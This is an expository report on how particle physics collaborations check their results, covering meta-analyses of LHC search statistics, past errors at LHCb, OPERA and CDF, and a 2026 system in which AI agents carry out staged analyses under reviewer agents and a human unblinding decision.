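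Nachman and Rudelius (2012), in *Evidence for Conservatism in LHC SUSY Searches*, tested searches for supersymmetry, a theory in which every known particle has an undiscovered partner. They took 14 papers based on the 2011 data, seven from each collaboration. Many of the signal regions overlapped, so they selected or recalculated 137 that were roughly independent. For each one they computed

p = ∫ φ(λ | μ, σ) × P(N ≥ n | λ) dλ

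Here n is the observed number of events and μ ± σ is the predicted background. The bell curve φ describes how likely each possible true background λ is, and P is the chance of seeing at least n events if the background is λ. The integral averages that chance over all possible backgrounds.

Correct predictions should produce p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. The spread is not perfectly even because events come in whole numbers. For example, a region with an expected background of half an event usually contains none, which gives a p-value of 1. After allowing for this, Nachman and Rudelius found too few p-values below 0.3, by 3.1 standard deviations, and too few at the two ends of the range (below 0.2 or above 0.8), by 2.8 standard deviations. Their test of the whole distribution gave a less striking probability of 0.018. They considered overestimated uncertainties the most likely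 cause, but warned that they had looked for a cause only after seeing the distribution. Blinding is meant to prevent analysts from making similar choices after seeing their results.

A second study, Nachman and Rudelius's *A Meta-analysis of the 8 TeV ATLAS and CMS SUSY Searches* (2014), found a different pattern in 17 ATLAS and 12 CMS papers based on the 2012 data. The number of large excesses was about right, but there were too few large deficits, by 1.65σ at ATLAS and 2.77σ at CMS. Nachman and Rudelius offered three possible explanations: the uncertainties did not follow the assumed curves, the methods for estimating backgrounds produced estimates that were too low, or new particles were adding events. LHC searches have found no such particles since, so the last explanation now looks unlikely. If the methods were at fault, reviewers repeatedly approved papers with the same problem.

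Later studies used exclusion limits, which cover a wider range of searches. When a team finds no signal, it plots its observed upper limit, usually for a series of possible particle masses. It also plots the limit it expected, surrounded by 1σ and 2σ bands. In *A Meta-Analysis of LHC Results*, Açıksöz, Çark and colleagues (2019) measured how often the observed limit lay inside these bands in 56 papers from 2016 to 2018. The 2σ bands contained about the expected share of points. The 1σ bands contained 69.0 per cent of the ATLAS points, close to the expected 68.3 per cent, and 74.0 per cent of the CMS points, somewhat more than expected.

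In November 2026 Sahin and Özcan extended the work to 28 ATLAS papers and 27 CMS papers from 2020 to 2025. Özcan is a member of ATLAS. They used an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, to review and extend their code, and reviewed all the code and results themselves. Points on the same plot share a background estimate, and plots in the same paper share data, so treating every point as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty. So they repeated the calculation on random samples of whole papers and used the variation between samples as the uncertainty. They also reanalysed the earlier papers, with some additions. The table gives their results for both periods, counting every plot (or group of very similar plots) equally.

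| | Inside 1σ band | Inside 2σ band |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 68.3% | 95.4% |
| CMS, 2016–2018 | 75.1 ± 3.4% | 96.2 ± 1.6% |
| ATLAS, 2016–2018 | 65.4 ± 3.5% | 94.5 ± 1.9% |
| CMS, 2020–2025 | 66.1 ± 4.4% | 95.3 ± 1.9% |
| ATLAS, 2020–2025 | 73.3 ± 7.6% | 99.2 ± 0.4% |

The recent CMS results agree well with expectation. At ATLAS, the share of observed limits inside the 1σ band is compatible with the expected 68.3 per cent, but the share inside the 2σ band is clearly too high. Only 0.8 per cent of the limits lie outside that band, when 4.6 per cent should. In 2016–2018, CMS, not ATLAS, had too many points inside a band, so it is unlikely that one collaboration has a permanently more cautious culture.

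### Why the bands may be too wide

Overcautious uncertainties are the most obvious explanation. Suppose a team expects 100 background events and knows this number to within 10. Chance adds a fluctuation of √100, or 10, so the observed count typically differs from the prediction by √(10² + 10²), or about 14. If the team doubles its systematic uncertainty to 20 to be safe, it will state a total uncertainty of √(10² + 20²), or about 22. The data will fall within the stated 1σ about 89 per cent of the time, and within 2σ about 99.8 per cent of the time.

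A smaller exaggeration would be enough to explain the ATLAS results. If results follow a bell curve, bands one third too wide would contain about 82 per cent and 99.2 per cent of them. Sahin and Özcan got close to this for ATLAS, at 81.8 and 99.5 per cent, when they gave every point equal weight instead of every plot.

Physicists sometimes overestimate their uncertainties on purpose. Junk and Lyons say that a team prefers to state its systematic uncertainties too large if it needs a preliminary result quickly and has not finished studying them. Internal review may add to the problem, because a reviewer can easily ask for one more uncertainty "to be safe", and a team in a hurry may find it quicker to add it than to prove it unnecessary. The result is then less likely to be embarrassingly wrong, but also less informative. Junk and Lyons add that an inflated uncertainty can cause trouble later,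 when physicists combine several measurements. The combined fit may overestimate how sensitive the measurement is to some source of error, and so give a total uncertainty that is too small.

Low event counts can produce the same pattern even when nobody is overcautious. In simulated searches that expected one background event, Sahin and Özcan found 92 per cent of the observed limits inside the 1σ band. Such a search cannot observe fewer than zero events, so its limit can hardly be much stronger than expected. With 50 expected events, the fractions were nearly normal, at 71 per cent inside the 1σ band and 97 per cent inside the 2σ band.

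The bands may also depend on the data they are supposed to test. Common statistical software fits the background to the observed data before calculating the expected limit, so the bands partly follow any fluctuation. Many readers assume instead that a team calculates this limit before looking at the signal region. In the simulations, the fit mattered only when the background was uncertain by half its size or more and the signal region itself reduced that uncertainty. A quick search of the recent papers found none that stated which method the team had used. Sahin and Özcan doubt that the fit explains the whole effect, because most analyses fix their backgrounds in control regions. They think the most likely explanation for ATLAS is a combination of bands that are too wide and searches with few events, but they cannot tell whether it comes from a common practice or from particular analyses.

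### What good calibration leaves open

The CMS test can detect only errors that are both large and common. Suppose one result in ten contained a mistake that shifted it by 2σ. About half of those results would fall outside the 2σ band, and the share of all results inside it would drop from 95.4 to about 91 per cent. The measured share of 95.3 ± 1.9 per cent makes that unlikely. But if only three results in a hundred had such a mistake, the share would be about 94 per cent, which is well within the uncertainty. Mistakes that shifted a result by 1σ could affect one result in ten and still go unnoticed.

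Opposite deviations can also cancel out in an average. In the CMS papers from 2020 to 2022, 98.1 ± 1.0 per cent of the points lay inside the 2σ band, compared with 89.5 ± 3.9 per cent in the papers from 2023 to 2025. The difference is about two standard deviations, so it may be due to chance, but the close agreement for the whole period may also be partly luck.

Some mistakes cannot affect the test. If a team gets the efficiency for detecting its signal wrong, the expected and observed limits normally move together, so the observed limit stays in the same place within its bands. The two ATLAS errata from 2025 would not affect the test either, because a missing fraction or a mislabelled axis can change what a limit means by a large factor without moving any point from one band to another.

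Even perfect calibration would not show that internal review had produced it, because the collaborations also have dedicated calibration groups, shared statistical software, control regions and blinding, any of which could keep the uncertainties accurate. There are no comparable papers that skipped only internal review, and the studies don't include results that reviewers stopped. Surprising results also receive extra checks, which can make the published results agree with the predictions a little too well.

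A collaboration could better measure the effect of review by comparing versions of the same analysis. CMS teams freeze their work before pre-approval, so someone with access could compare each frozen result with the published one and find out the reason for any change. This would show how many errors were caught, but not how many were missed.

### Planting something for reviewers to find

We can measure how many errors reviewers miss only if someone knows the right answer in advance. Physicists at LIGO (in Washington State and Louisiana) and Virgo (in Italy) look for gravitational waves, ripples in space produced by events such as the merger of two black holes. They tested their whole collaboration by letting a few people secretly move the detectors' mirrors to create false signals. Other members knew that this could happen, but not when.

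On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded a planted signal that looked like a merger. Members analysing it did not know it was planted. They nicknamed it the "Big Dog" because it seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major. They spent about six months analysing it, questioning one another's work and drafting a paper, and estimated that noise would imitate such a signal only about once in 7,000 years. The collaboration's leaders opened an envelope at a meeting in California on 14 March 2011 and revealed that the signal had been planted.

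The test covered the whole process, from the detectors to a paper ready for submission. The collaboration passed by noticing the signal, measuring it and agreeing to claim a detection. In an earlier test, in 2007, members noticed a weaker planted signal but decided that the evidence was not strong enough to announce a detection.

The Big Dog did not test whether reviewers catch mistakes, because the planted signal behaved like a real one and the right response was to believe it. To test that, the organisers would have had to put a wrong calibration into someone's analysis or create a burst of noise that imitated a merger. The members also knew that any strong signal might be planted, which may have made them more careful than usual or less excited.

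One success says very little about a rate in any case. If reviewers find every one of n planted errors, the lowest catch rate compatible with this at 95 per cent confidence is

lowest catch rate = 0.05^(1/n)

If reviewers catch a single planted error, we can be 95 per cent confident only that their catch rate is at least 5 per cent. Catching ten out of ten would raise that lower bound to 74 per cent, and catching 59 out of 59 would raise it to 95 per cent. A collaboration that publishes about 100 papers a year could run that many trials fairly quickly, but every planted error would take up reviewers' time and might damage their trust in the analysts.

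The organisers would also have to keep planted errors out of print. They could borrow the final check of the Swiss neutron experiment and rerun the same code without the planted error, to show that the published number was free of it. They can plant only errors they can imagine, and because they have much the same training as the reviewers, they are unlikely to think of the errors that everyone in the field overlooks.

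### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Capture-recapture, the method ecologists use to count fish, does not require anyone to plant errors. Two reviewers read the same analysis separately and write down every error they find. Suppose that one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that this reviewer finds about half of all errors. If 10 errors are about half, the total is about 20:

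estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

errors found by at least one reviewer = 12 + 10 − 6 = 16

About 4 errors therefore remain, and the two reviewers together caught about 80 per cent of the total. The estimate is rough because there are so few errors. With one more error on both lists, the estimated total would have been about 17, with 2 left to find, and with one fewer it would have been 24, with 7 left.

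Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, and it can be far too low even if each reviewer could find any of the errors. Suppose two reviewers check an analysis that contains 10 easy errors and 10 hard ones, and each reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of finding any given easy error and a 10 per cent chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each reviewer finds 10 errors, and 8.2 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 12.2. The reviewers have found 11.8 errors together, so they would conclude that almost none were left, when about 8 remain, nearly all of them hard.

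Dividing the work has the opposite effect. If one reviewer concentrates on the statistics and the other on the detector, their lists of errors will hardly overlap, and the formula will give a high estimate of undiscovered errors even if few remain.

CMS's existing comments would be awkward to use because members can read what others have posted before they write their own. Some will leave out a point that a colleague has already made, while others will repeat it. Many comments are also suggestions about wording, so somebody would first have to decide which ones identified real errors. A small change would make the data more useful. Two members of an ARC could each submit a list of errors before seeing the other's, and the committee could later record which errors the team accepted as real.

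## What errors have passed internal review, and why?

Three collaborations announced results between 2011 and 2021 that seemed to contradict established physics, and each later traced its result to a mistake. LHCb had counted other particles as electrons, OPERA had a badly connected optical fibre, and CDF had modelled its jets and backgrounds incorrectly. All three had checked their work at length, but the checks did not cover the part that was wrong. The 750 GeV excess of 2015 was a chance fluctuation, not a mistake.

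### LHCb: hadrons counted as electrons

LHCb is an LHC experiment that studies particles containing bottom quarks. It tested lepton universality, the Standard Model rule that electrons and muons interact identically apart from the effects of their different masses. The test compares two rare decays of the B meson, one into a kaon and two muons, the other into a kaon and two electrons (strictly, an electron and its antiparticle):

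R_K = rate of B → Kμμ ÷ rate of B → Kee

The Standard Model predicts that the ratio R_K is 1, to within about 1 per cent. LHCb first reported a low value in 2014. According to Scientific American's *Hint of Crack in Standard Model Vanishes in LHC Data*, the discrepancy became more conspicuous over time, whereas a fluke would normally fade. In *Test of lepton universality in beauty-quark decays* (2021), LHCb reported a value of 0.846, with an uncertainty of about 0.04. This was 3.1σ below the prediction, and LHCb called it evidence that lepton universality was broken.

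The team worried mainly that electrons radiate photons as they cross the detector, which makes them harder to reconstruct than muons. It therefore divided the rate of each rare decay by that of a common decay with the same final particles, in which the two electrons or muons come from a J/ψ meson. The J/ψ is known to decay equally often into electron pairs and muon pairs. If the simulation overstates the chance of detecting an electron, it does so for both the rare and the common decay, and most of the error cancels. The team's corrections to its simulation changed the ratio between the J/ψ's muon and electron decays by 20 per cent, but changed R_K by only 3 per cent.

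Two control measurements, which should both equal 1, supported the method. The simple J/ψ ratio was 0.981 ± 0.020, and the full calculation, applied to a heavier particle related to the J/ψ, gave 0.997 ± 0.011. The team finished these checks before it looked at R_K. It also found that the newest data agreed well with the older data.

These checks tested how many real electrons the detector missed, but were much less sensitive to how many other particles were misidentified as electrons. Pions and kaons occasionally leave a signal like an electron's. If a B meson decays into a kaon and two pions, and both pions are misidentified as electrons, the event looks like the rare decay and has nearly the right mass. The 2021 paper stated that its identification requirements had reduced this background to a "negligible level".

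The J/ψ measurements could hardly have exposed the problem, because the common decays outnumber the rare ones by orders of magnitude. If 100 false pairs entered each sample, they would inflate a count of 1,000 rare decays by 10 per cent, but a count of 100,000 J/ψ decays by only 0.1 per cent. Comparing old and new data did not reveal the problem either, since the same selection lets in a similar share of false electrons every year. False electrons inflate the denominator of R_K, so R_K comes out too low.

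LHCb published a revised analysis of the same data in December 2022. Aaij, Abdelmotteleb and colleagues (2022), in *Test of lepton universality in b→sℓ+ℓ− decays*, attribute most of the change to two corrections. Stricter electron identification raised R_K by 0.064, and including the remaining false electrons in the fit raised it by another 0.038:

0.846 + 0.064 + 0.038 = 0.948

The new measurement was 0.949, with a statistical uncertainty of about 0.042 and a systematic uncertainty of 0.022. This is closer to the sum than one should expect, because the longer companion paper, *Measurement of lepton universality parameters* (2022), estimates that the changed selection alone would typically shift R_K by 0.033 at random. LHCb measured three related ratios at the same time, and the four together agreed with the Standard Model to within 0.2σ.

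The two corrections total 0.102, more than eight times the systematic uncertainty of 0.012 that LHCb stated in 2021. The new systematic uncertainty is larger, even though the analysis is better, because the team now knows about a source of error it had left out.

The team had good reason to think the background was small, because in simulation each kind of false event contributed little compared with the statistical uncertainty. But B mesons can decay into hadrons (particles made of quarks, such as pions and kaons) in many ways, some of them poorly measured, and the total was not small. For the new analysis, the team measured the total from real data. It collected events in which the supposed electrons failed the strict identification requirements. Most of these particles were hadrons. The team then weighted each event by the measured probability that such a particle would pass.

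EPFL's *Lepton universality restored* credits two physicists at the Swiss institute, Renato Quagliani and Lesya Shchutska, with developing the method for events with two false electrons. LHCb spokesperson Chris Parkes told CERN Courier (*LHCb brings leptons into line*, 2022) that the earlier work had underestimated the background and described its distribution incorrectly in the fit.

The team demonstrated the problem by leaving the false electrons out of its fit and varying how strictly it identified electrons. R_K drifted as the requirements changed and levelled off only when they were strict. The true ratio cannot depend on how strictly the team selects electrons, so the drift meant the sample was contaminated. When the team included the false electrons in the fit, the drift disappeared.

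The theorist Gino Isidori praised LHCb for being "honest" about the problems but regretted that it had taken so long to find them. *The LHCb Experiment* (2026), an overview, notes that the false electrons still form a small peak inside the signal region, and physicists now have to include that peak in the fit.

### OPERA: a loose connection

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, very light particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled faster than light. CERN had sent them through the Earth's crust to OPERA's detector, 730 kilometres away in the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner. The uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so chance was not a plausible explanation.

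An earlier measurement also made the claim hard to believe. Neutrinos from a supernova in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, and OPERA's excess was about 12,000 times larger than that limit. However, the supernova neutrinos had much lower energies, so they did not strictly rule out OPERA's result.

OPERA had taken great care over the difficult parts of the measurement. The collaboration knew the distance to within 20 centimetres, and its position monitoring detected a 7-centimetre ground shift from the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. The Swiss national metrology institute calibrated the timing systems at both ends, and its German counterpart independently checked the link between them in 2011. The team also worked blind, using out-of-date timing corrections until it had settled its method.

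In the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) explain what went wrong. A GPS receiver on the surface sent a time signal to OPERA's master clock through 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre. The team measured the delay as 40,996 nanoseconds in July 2006, confirmed it in June 2007, and used that figure from then on. When the team measured again in December 2011, the delay was 73 nanoseconds longer.

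By mid-February 2012 the team had found an optical cable that was not properly plugged in. Less light reached the receiver, so its circuit took longer to register each pulse. This made the master clock run late, so OPERA recorded every neutrino as arriving too early. After the team reconnected the cable, the signal delay returned to 40,994 nanoseconds.

The team found a second fault in the same months. The oscillator in the master clock ran fast by 0.124 parts per million. The clock corrected itself every 0.6 seconds, so by the end of each cycle the error had grown to

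0.6 s × 0.124 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 74 nanoseconds

This fault made the neutrinos seem late, so it partly offset the effect of the cable. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, a result consistent with travel at the speed of light.

The records of two experiments had contained evidence of the fault for years. Cosmic rays produce muons, and a few of these travelled almost horizontally through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector called LVD. *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) describes how physicists from Bologna compared the arrival times. Only about two such muons came each week, so the physicists needed several months of data. According to *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012), the comparison showed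 that the two detectors' clocks had differed by about 73 nanoseconds from mid-2008 to the end of 2011.

ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, timed seven neutrinos from late 2011 and found that they travelled at the speed of light. OPERA repeated its measurement in May 2012 with better timing equipment. That paper, also called *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012), gives a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds from light's travel time, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.4 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 3.0.

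Blinding could not have revealed the fault, because the wrong delay entered the calculation regardless of what anyone hoped to find. An additional test late in 2011 also missed it. CERN's normal pulses lasted 10.5 microseconds, so the team had to work out the neutrinos' departure times statistically, and critics suspected this step. CERN therefore sent much shorter pulses, but the neutrinos still seemed early because the test relied on the same fibre.

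Some members of OPERA wanted more checks before the announcement and kept their names off the first paper. The disagreement continued after the team found the faults, and in March 2012 the spokesperson and the physics coordinator resigned following a vote of no confidence. As with CDF's ghost events, the dissenters were right that the result was not ready but had not identified the cause.

### CDF: a bump made by the simulation

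CDF's case began with *Invariant Mass Distribution of Jet Pairs* (April 2011). The collaboration had selected events with a W boson and two jets, and found more of them than expected where the combined mass of the jets was between 120 and 160 GeV. A new particle decaying into two jets could have produced this excess.

The team had taken its event selection, with minimal changes, from an earlier study of pairs of W and Z bosons, so it had little opportunity to adjust the selection in favour of the bump. This did not protect against errors in the predicted background. Most of the events came from an ordinary process, a W boson produced together with unrelated jets. The excess was small compared with this background, so its size depended on how accurately CDF predicted the background's shape.

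Jet energies affect that shape. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the expected number of events halves with every 30 GeV of mass. If jet energies in the simulation are off by 2 per cent, the curve moves by 3 GeV at a mass of 150 GeV, and the prediction there changes by a factor of 2^(3/30), or about 7 per cent. A small error in energy can therefore produce a noticeable surplus of events in one part of a steep distribution.

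D0 did not find the same excess, which made a new particle unlikely but did not explain what CDF had seen. Aaltonen, Amerio and colleagues (2014), in *Invariant-mass distribution of jet pairs produced in association with a W boson*, repeated the study with CDF's full dataset and better modelling, and the data then agreed with the Standard Model.

CDF traced the bump to two faults. Jets that start from a gluon differ from jets that start from a quark, and the simulation had not reproduced the detector's response to both kinds correctly. CDF had also mismodelled events in which a jet was misidentified as an electron, a background similar to the one that misled LHCb.

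### The 750 GeV excess and the argument about false alarms

No one has found a comparable fault in the ATLAS and CMS analyses behind the 750 GeV excess. More review would not have removed the excess, because the photon pairs were in the data and the collaborations had stated the significance correctly.

A large research programme will produce such excesses. In 100 papers a year, chance alone would produce about two upward fluctuations of at least 2σ, even if each paper tested only one prediction.

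The physicist Andrew Fowlie thinks the field should nevertheless treat these episodes as failures. In *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"*, he estimates that there were roughly 500 publications about the excess. A type-1 error means rejecting the hypothesis of no effect when it is true. Fowlie adds a "type-1′ error", which also wastes the field's time and damages its credibility. In this error, physicists publicly doubt that hypothesis and put substantial work into explaining an effect that does not exist, even though nobody has announced a discovery.

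He blames this partly on p-values, which he says physicists treat as a measure of evidence although they usually exaggerate it. He cites a mathematical bound on how far a p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect. If a real effect and no effect seemed equally likely beforehand, then under mild assumptions

lowest probability of no effect = 1 ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ (−e × p × ln p))

where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 0.05, the probability that there is no effect is still at least 29 per cent. For LHCb's 2021 result, with p = 0.001, it is at least 1.8 per cent, or 18 times the p-value. Someone who had expected only one such hint in a hundred to be real should still have thought it at least 65 per cent likely that there was no effect.

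Fowlie also worries about how many tests physicists perform. Large public datasets and machine learning could let people search for anomalies on an unprecedented scale, and he suggests that they might have to register their planned analyses before getting access to the data.

Junk and Lyons published a detailed response, and Fowlie addressed some of its points in his final version. He accepted that they had not confused a p-value with the probability that there is no new effect. By his account, they also argued that experimenters usually use p-values only to limit how often they make false discoveries, not to measure evidence. Fowlie considers this an oversimplification and asks why physicists would respond to an excess below 5σ at all if they did not regard it as evidence.

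Fowlie has the better argument on that point, since collaborations themselves call a 3σ result "evidence". It is less clear what a collaboration should do about it. Its reviewers can make sure a paper states the significance honestly, but they cannot stop theorists from writing 500 papers. Withholding every weak excess would also hide information that other experiments need.

Neither side's way of counting captures the LHCb and CDF errors well. A record of false discoveries omits both, because neither collaboration claimed a 5σ discovery. Fowlie's category includes them but groups them with chance fluctuations, which need a different remedy. A better measure of evidence would have made physicists more cautious about LHCb's result, but it would not have revealed the particles misidentified as electrons.

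### Which stage could have found each fault?

The table sorts the failures by cause.

| Cause | Case | Best opportunity to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in an input everyone trusted | OPERA's fibre delay, CDF's jet energies | A fresh measurement or calibration check before unblinding |
| A background nobody modelled | LHCb's false electrons | Close review of the method before unblinding |
| Pressure to publish | Possibly a factor at OPERA | The decision to release the result |
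| Chance | The 750 GeV excess | None, only more data |

Reviewers could have asked when the OPERA team last measured each delay, even though they could not have found the loose cable by reading documents. At CERN's end of the beam, physicists had measured a similar delay three times in two years. The figure for the fibre at Gran Sasso was more than four years old when OPERA announced its result. A list of inputs with measurement dates would have made this difference obvious, and measuring the fibre again was routine.

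CDF physicists could have caught the problem with jet energies during calibration, before anyone reviewed the search itself, by comparing simulation with real data in samples containing different shares of quark and gluon jets. The search used the same energy corrections as many other CDF analyses, so its godparents (the internal reviewers) had little reason to reopen them for one paper.

LHCb's conveners and reviewers had a better chance of catching the error. Without suspecting any particular background, they could have asked the team to repeat the measurement with stricter electron identification. The team could have done this while R_K was still hidden, by displaying only how much it changed. Later readers with only the draft had less chance, because they would have read that the background was negligible and could not have tested that claim. *Nature Physics* published the paper in 2022,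 so its referees evidently accepted the claim too.

Pressure to publish is harder to show as a cause of any of these errors. OPERA measured its fibre again about ten weeks after the announcement, once the beam had stopped for the winter. If it had waited until then to publish, it would probably have found the loose cable first. But LHCb's 2021 paper came seven years after its first hint, so haste does not explain that error. The extra time did not help while the team kept using essentially the same method.

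These cases are also a biased sample, because each error produced a surprising result that many people wanted to explain. If the true value of R_K had been 1.12, the same share of false electrons would have lowered the measured value to about 1, as the Standard Model predicts. LHCb would have reported agreement, and physicists would have had much less reason to look for the mistake.

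## What happened when AI agents were put through the same stages?

In 2026 a group of physicists, most of them at MIT, had AI agents work through a copy of the collaborations' procedure, with staged reviews, blinding and a human decision about unblinding. The agents finished each analysis in about ten hours. The group could compare nine results with published values, and eight agreed to within two standard deviations. Reviewer agents caught some real mistakes, but nobody seems to have published a run of the same system without reviewers, so it is unclear how much the review improved the results.

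### How Just Furnish Context works

Moreno and colleagues named their system Just Furnish Context (JFC). It runs on Claude Code, a program from Anthropic that lets its Claude models write and execute software. A human starts it with a prompt that describes the measurement and gives the location of the data. An orchestrator agent assigns the work to other agents and writes no analysis code itself. Every agent starts without memory of earlier work and receives only the documents its task requires. The agents pass information through documents and a log that they can add to but not edit.

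The agents had standing instructions on how an analysis proceeds, which conventions the field follows and what each agent must deliver. Most of the analyses used data from ALEPH, a detector at the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), which occupied the LHC's tunnel until 2000. For these, the agents could also search a library of 575 ALEPH papers, theses and conference reports. They had no such library for CMS data.

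Every phase ends with a written document and a review:

| Phase | Work | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategy | Survey two or three published analyses, plan the selection, define what to hide | Four agents |
| 2. Exploration | List the available data, rank the useful variables | Self-review and plot validator |
| 3. Processing | Apply the selection, estimate backgrounds, test the method | One reviewer and plot validator |
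| 4a. Expected results | Fit artificial data, write the first analysis note | Five reviewers and arbiter |
| 4b. Partial unblinding | Fit 10 per cent of the signal region | Same panel, then a human |
| 4c. Full unblinding | Fit all the data | Critical reviewer and plot validator |
| 5. Documentation | Finish the note and figures | All six reviewers and arbiter |

### Six reviewers and an arbiter

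The physics reviewer acts as a senior member of an ARC. It sees only the original prompt and the document under review, without the methodology, conventions, checklists or earlier feedback, so that it judges the work as an outside referee would. A reviewer working from a checklist is likely to miss whatever the checklist leaves out, and this arrangement gives JFC one reviewer without that limitation.

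The critical reviewer reads all the rules and applies them in eight required steps. These include comparing the analysis with published ones, asking what a competing group would have that this one lacks, and checking whether a later phase has spoiled something that worked earlier. A constructive reviewer suggests improvements and estimates the effort each would take. The other three have narrower jobs. The rendering reviewer inspects the finished PDF, the bibliography validator checks that every cited work exists, and the plot validator runs 35 programmed checks on the figures and the numbers behind them.

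Reviewers put each problem in category A (it blocks the analysis), B (it weakens the analysis) or C (style). The arbiter, a seventh agent, reads the document and all the reviews, settles disagreements and can add problems that the reviewers missed. It then passes the phase, sends it back for revision, or refers a fundamental problem to a human or returns it to an earlier phase.

The arbiter can lower the category a reviewer chose, except when the plot validator raises one of ten "red flags", which automatically count as category A. These flags include a negative number of events, an efficiency above 100 per cent, a fit that fails to converge, and a control region where data and simulation differ by more than a factor of five. The limits are so wide that they catch only gross errors. A background estimate that is 30 per cent too high would not trigger any of the flags that Moreno and colleagues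 list.

### From artificial data to the human gate

Until phase 4b, the agents fit only artificial data, under a standing instruction to "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved". They then fit a random 10 per cent of the real signal-region data to look for obvious problems, and write a draft note and a checklist for unblinding:

- The background model passes its tests in every validation region.
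- The agents have evaluated the systematic uncertainties, and the fit is stable.
- The expected results make physical sense.
- When the agents add an artificial signal, the fit recovers it.
- The 10 per cent sample shows no unexpected problems.
- The arbiter has passed every review.
- The draft note is ready for publication except for the full results.

After the review, the system stops. A human receives the checklist, a summary of the note, the arbiter's decision and the main results from the 10 per cent sample. The human can approve full unblinding, request changes or halt the analysis. If the human requests changes, the agents return to phase 4b and go through its review again.

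Opening a small sample resembles the compromise that Junk and Lyons describe, but they would exclude the opened part from the final result, whereas JFC's last fit includes it. In the Higgs measurement described below, the human who approved the full unblinding probably already had a fair idea of the answer from a tenth of the data. The statistical uncertainty was ±0.23 with all the data, so it would be about 0.23 × √10 ≈ 0.73 with a tenth of them. The systematic uncertainty was much larger, at ±1.10, but most of its causes would affect both the early and final fits. The early result would therefore typically be within about 0.7 of the final one, which is less than the final uncertainty of 1.13.

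### Nine numbers to compare

Moreno and colleagues listed nine measurements on the project page for the first version of their work, from March 2026, and warned that none had been through peer review or a collaboration's review. The June version presents six analyses, five with ALEPH data and one with CMS data, all produced with Claude Opus 4.8. These analyses gave nine numbers that the group could compare with published values. The table shows the difference between each pair of values in standard deviations, using their combined uncertainty, and the last column gives the ratio of the agents' uncertainty to the published one.

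| Quantity | Published | JFC | Difference | Ratio of uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z boson mass (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | −0.6 | 13 |
| Z boson width (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.4508 ± 0.0124 | −3.4 | 3 |
| Peak rate of Z decays to hadrons (nanobarns) | 41.559 ± 0.058 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | +1.3 | 12 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | −0.7 | 21 |
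| Share of hadronic Z decays to bottom quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | −0.1 | 16 |
| Forward–backward asymmetry of bottom quarks | 0.093 ± 0.005 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | −0.9 | 5 |
| Effective weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.237 ± 0.005 | +0.8 | 5 |
| Strength of the strong force (α_s) | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | −0.6 | 22 |
| Higgs-to-tau signal strength | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 | 3 |

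The agents' agreement with the published results in eight of nine cases is less impressive than it sounds, because their uncertainties are 3 to 22 times the published ones. Moreno and colleagues caution that a small difference can reflect a large uncertainty. For example, the agents' value for the strong force is almost 10 per cent too low, but its uncertainty of about 17 per cent covers the error.

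The agents' value for the Z width was 1.8 per cent too low, with a stated uncertainty of 0.5 per cent. The width was one of only two quantities for which their uncertainty was within a factor of three of the published one. It describes how quickly Z production falls off as the collision energy moves away from the Z mass, so measuring it depends on comparing event rates at the peak with rates on either side. The agents' selection kept slightly different shares of events at different energies, and they did not fully correct for this. They identified this cause in their note but left the wrong value in place.

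The right answers were also public. In *HEP-Ex-Bench*, Novák, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent may match a published result only because it remembers the number or has found it online. The incorrect Z width is some evidence against simple copying. But knowing the expected answer can also affect when an analyst stops looking for mistakes, as Roodman suspected of human physicists.

### A measurement with no published answer

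One JFC result had no published value that the agents could have copied. A quark flying out of a collision emits gluons, and a Lund plane is a map of these emissions by angle and sideways momentum. Physicists had measured the density of emissions on this map only in proton collisions, where debris from the protons adds unrelated particles. The agents measured it in 1.29 million electron–positron collisions that ALEPH recorded in 1994. They found an average of 4.751 ± 0.224 emissions in each half of a collision.

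Moreno and colleagues believe that this is the first new particle physics measurement an AI agent has produced autonomously. Humans still chose the subject. In the prompt, they told the agents how to divide each event and group its particles, and that nobody had made the measurement in electron–positron collisions before. A physicist outside the group had preprocessed the ALEPH data.

The agents tested their result by changing the method that corrects for the detector's distortions, and the average moved by only 0.19 per cent. All such tests used the same detector simulation, because ALEPH's archive contains only one full sample. The agents therefore had to estimate the resulting uncertainty indirectly, at about 3 per cent. The measured density is 9 to 18 per cent above the predictions of four modern simulations. Moreno and colleagues call the result a candidate for others to check.

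### What the review caught

The best example of a useful review comes from the Lund plane analysis. In their first draft, the agents claimed that the data excluded the simulations "at high significance". The reviewers traced this claim to an oversimplified treatment of correlated uncertainties. An error in one correction can shift many parts of the map together, so disagreements with a simulation in those parts are not independent evidence against it. The reviewers forced a revision, and the final version does not claim to exclude any simulation. A check of the plots alone could easily have missed the overstatement.

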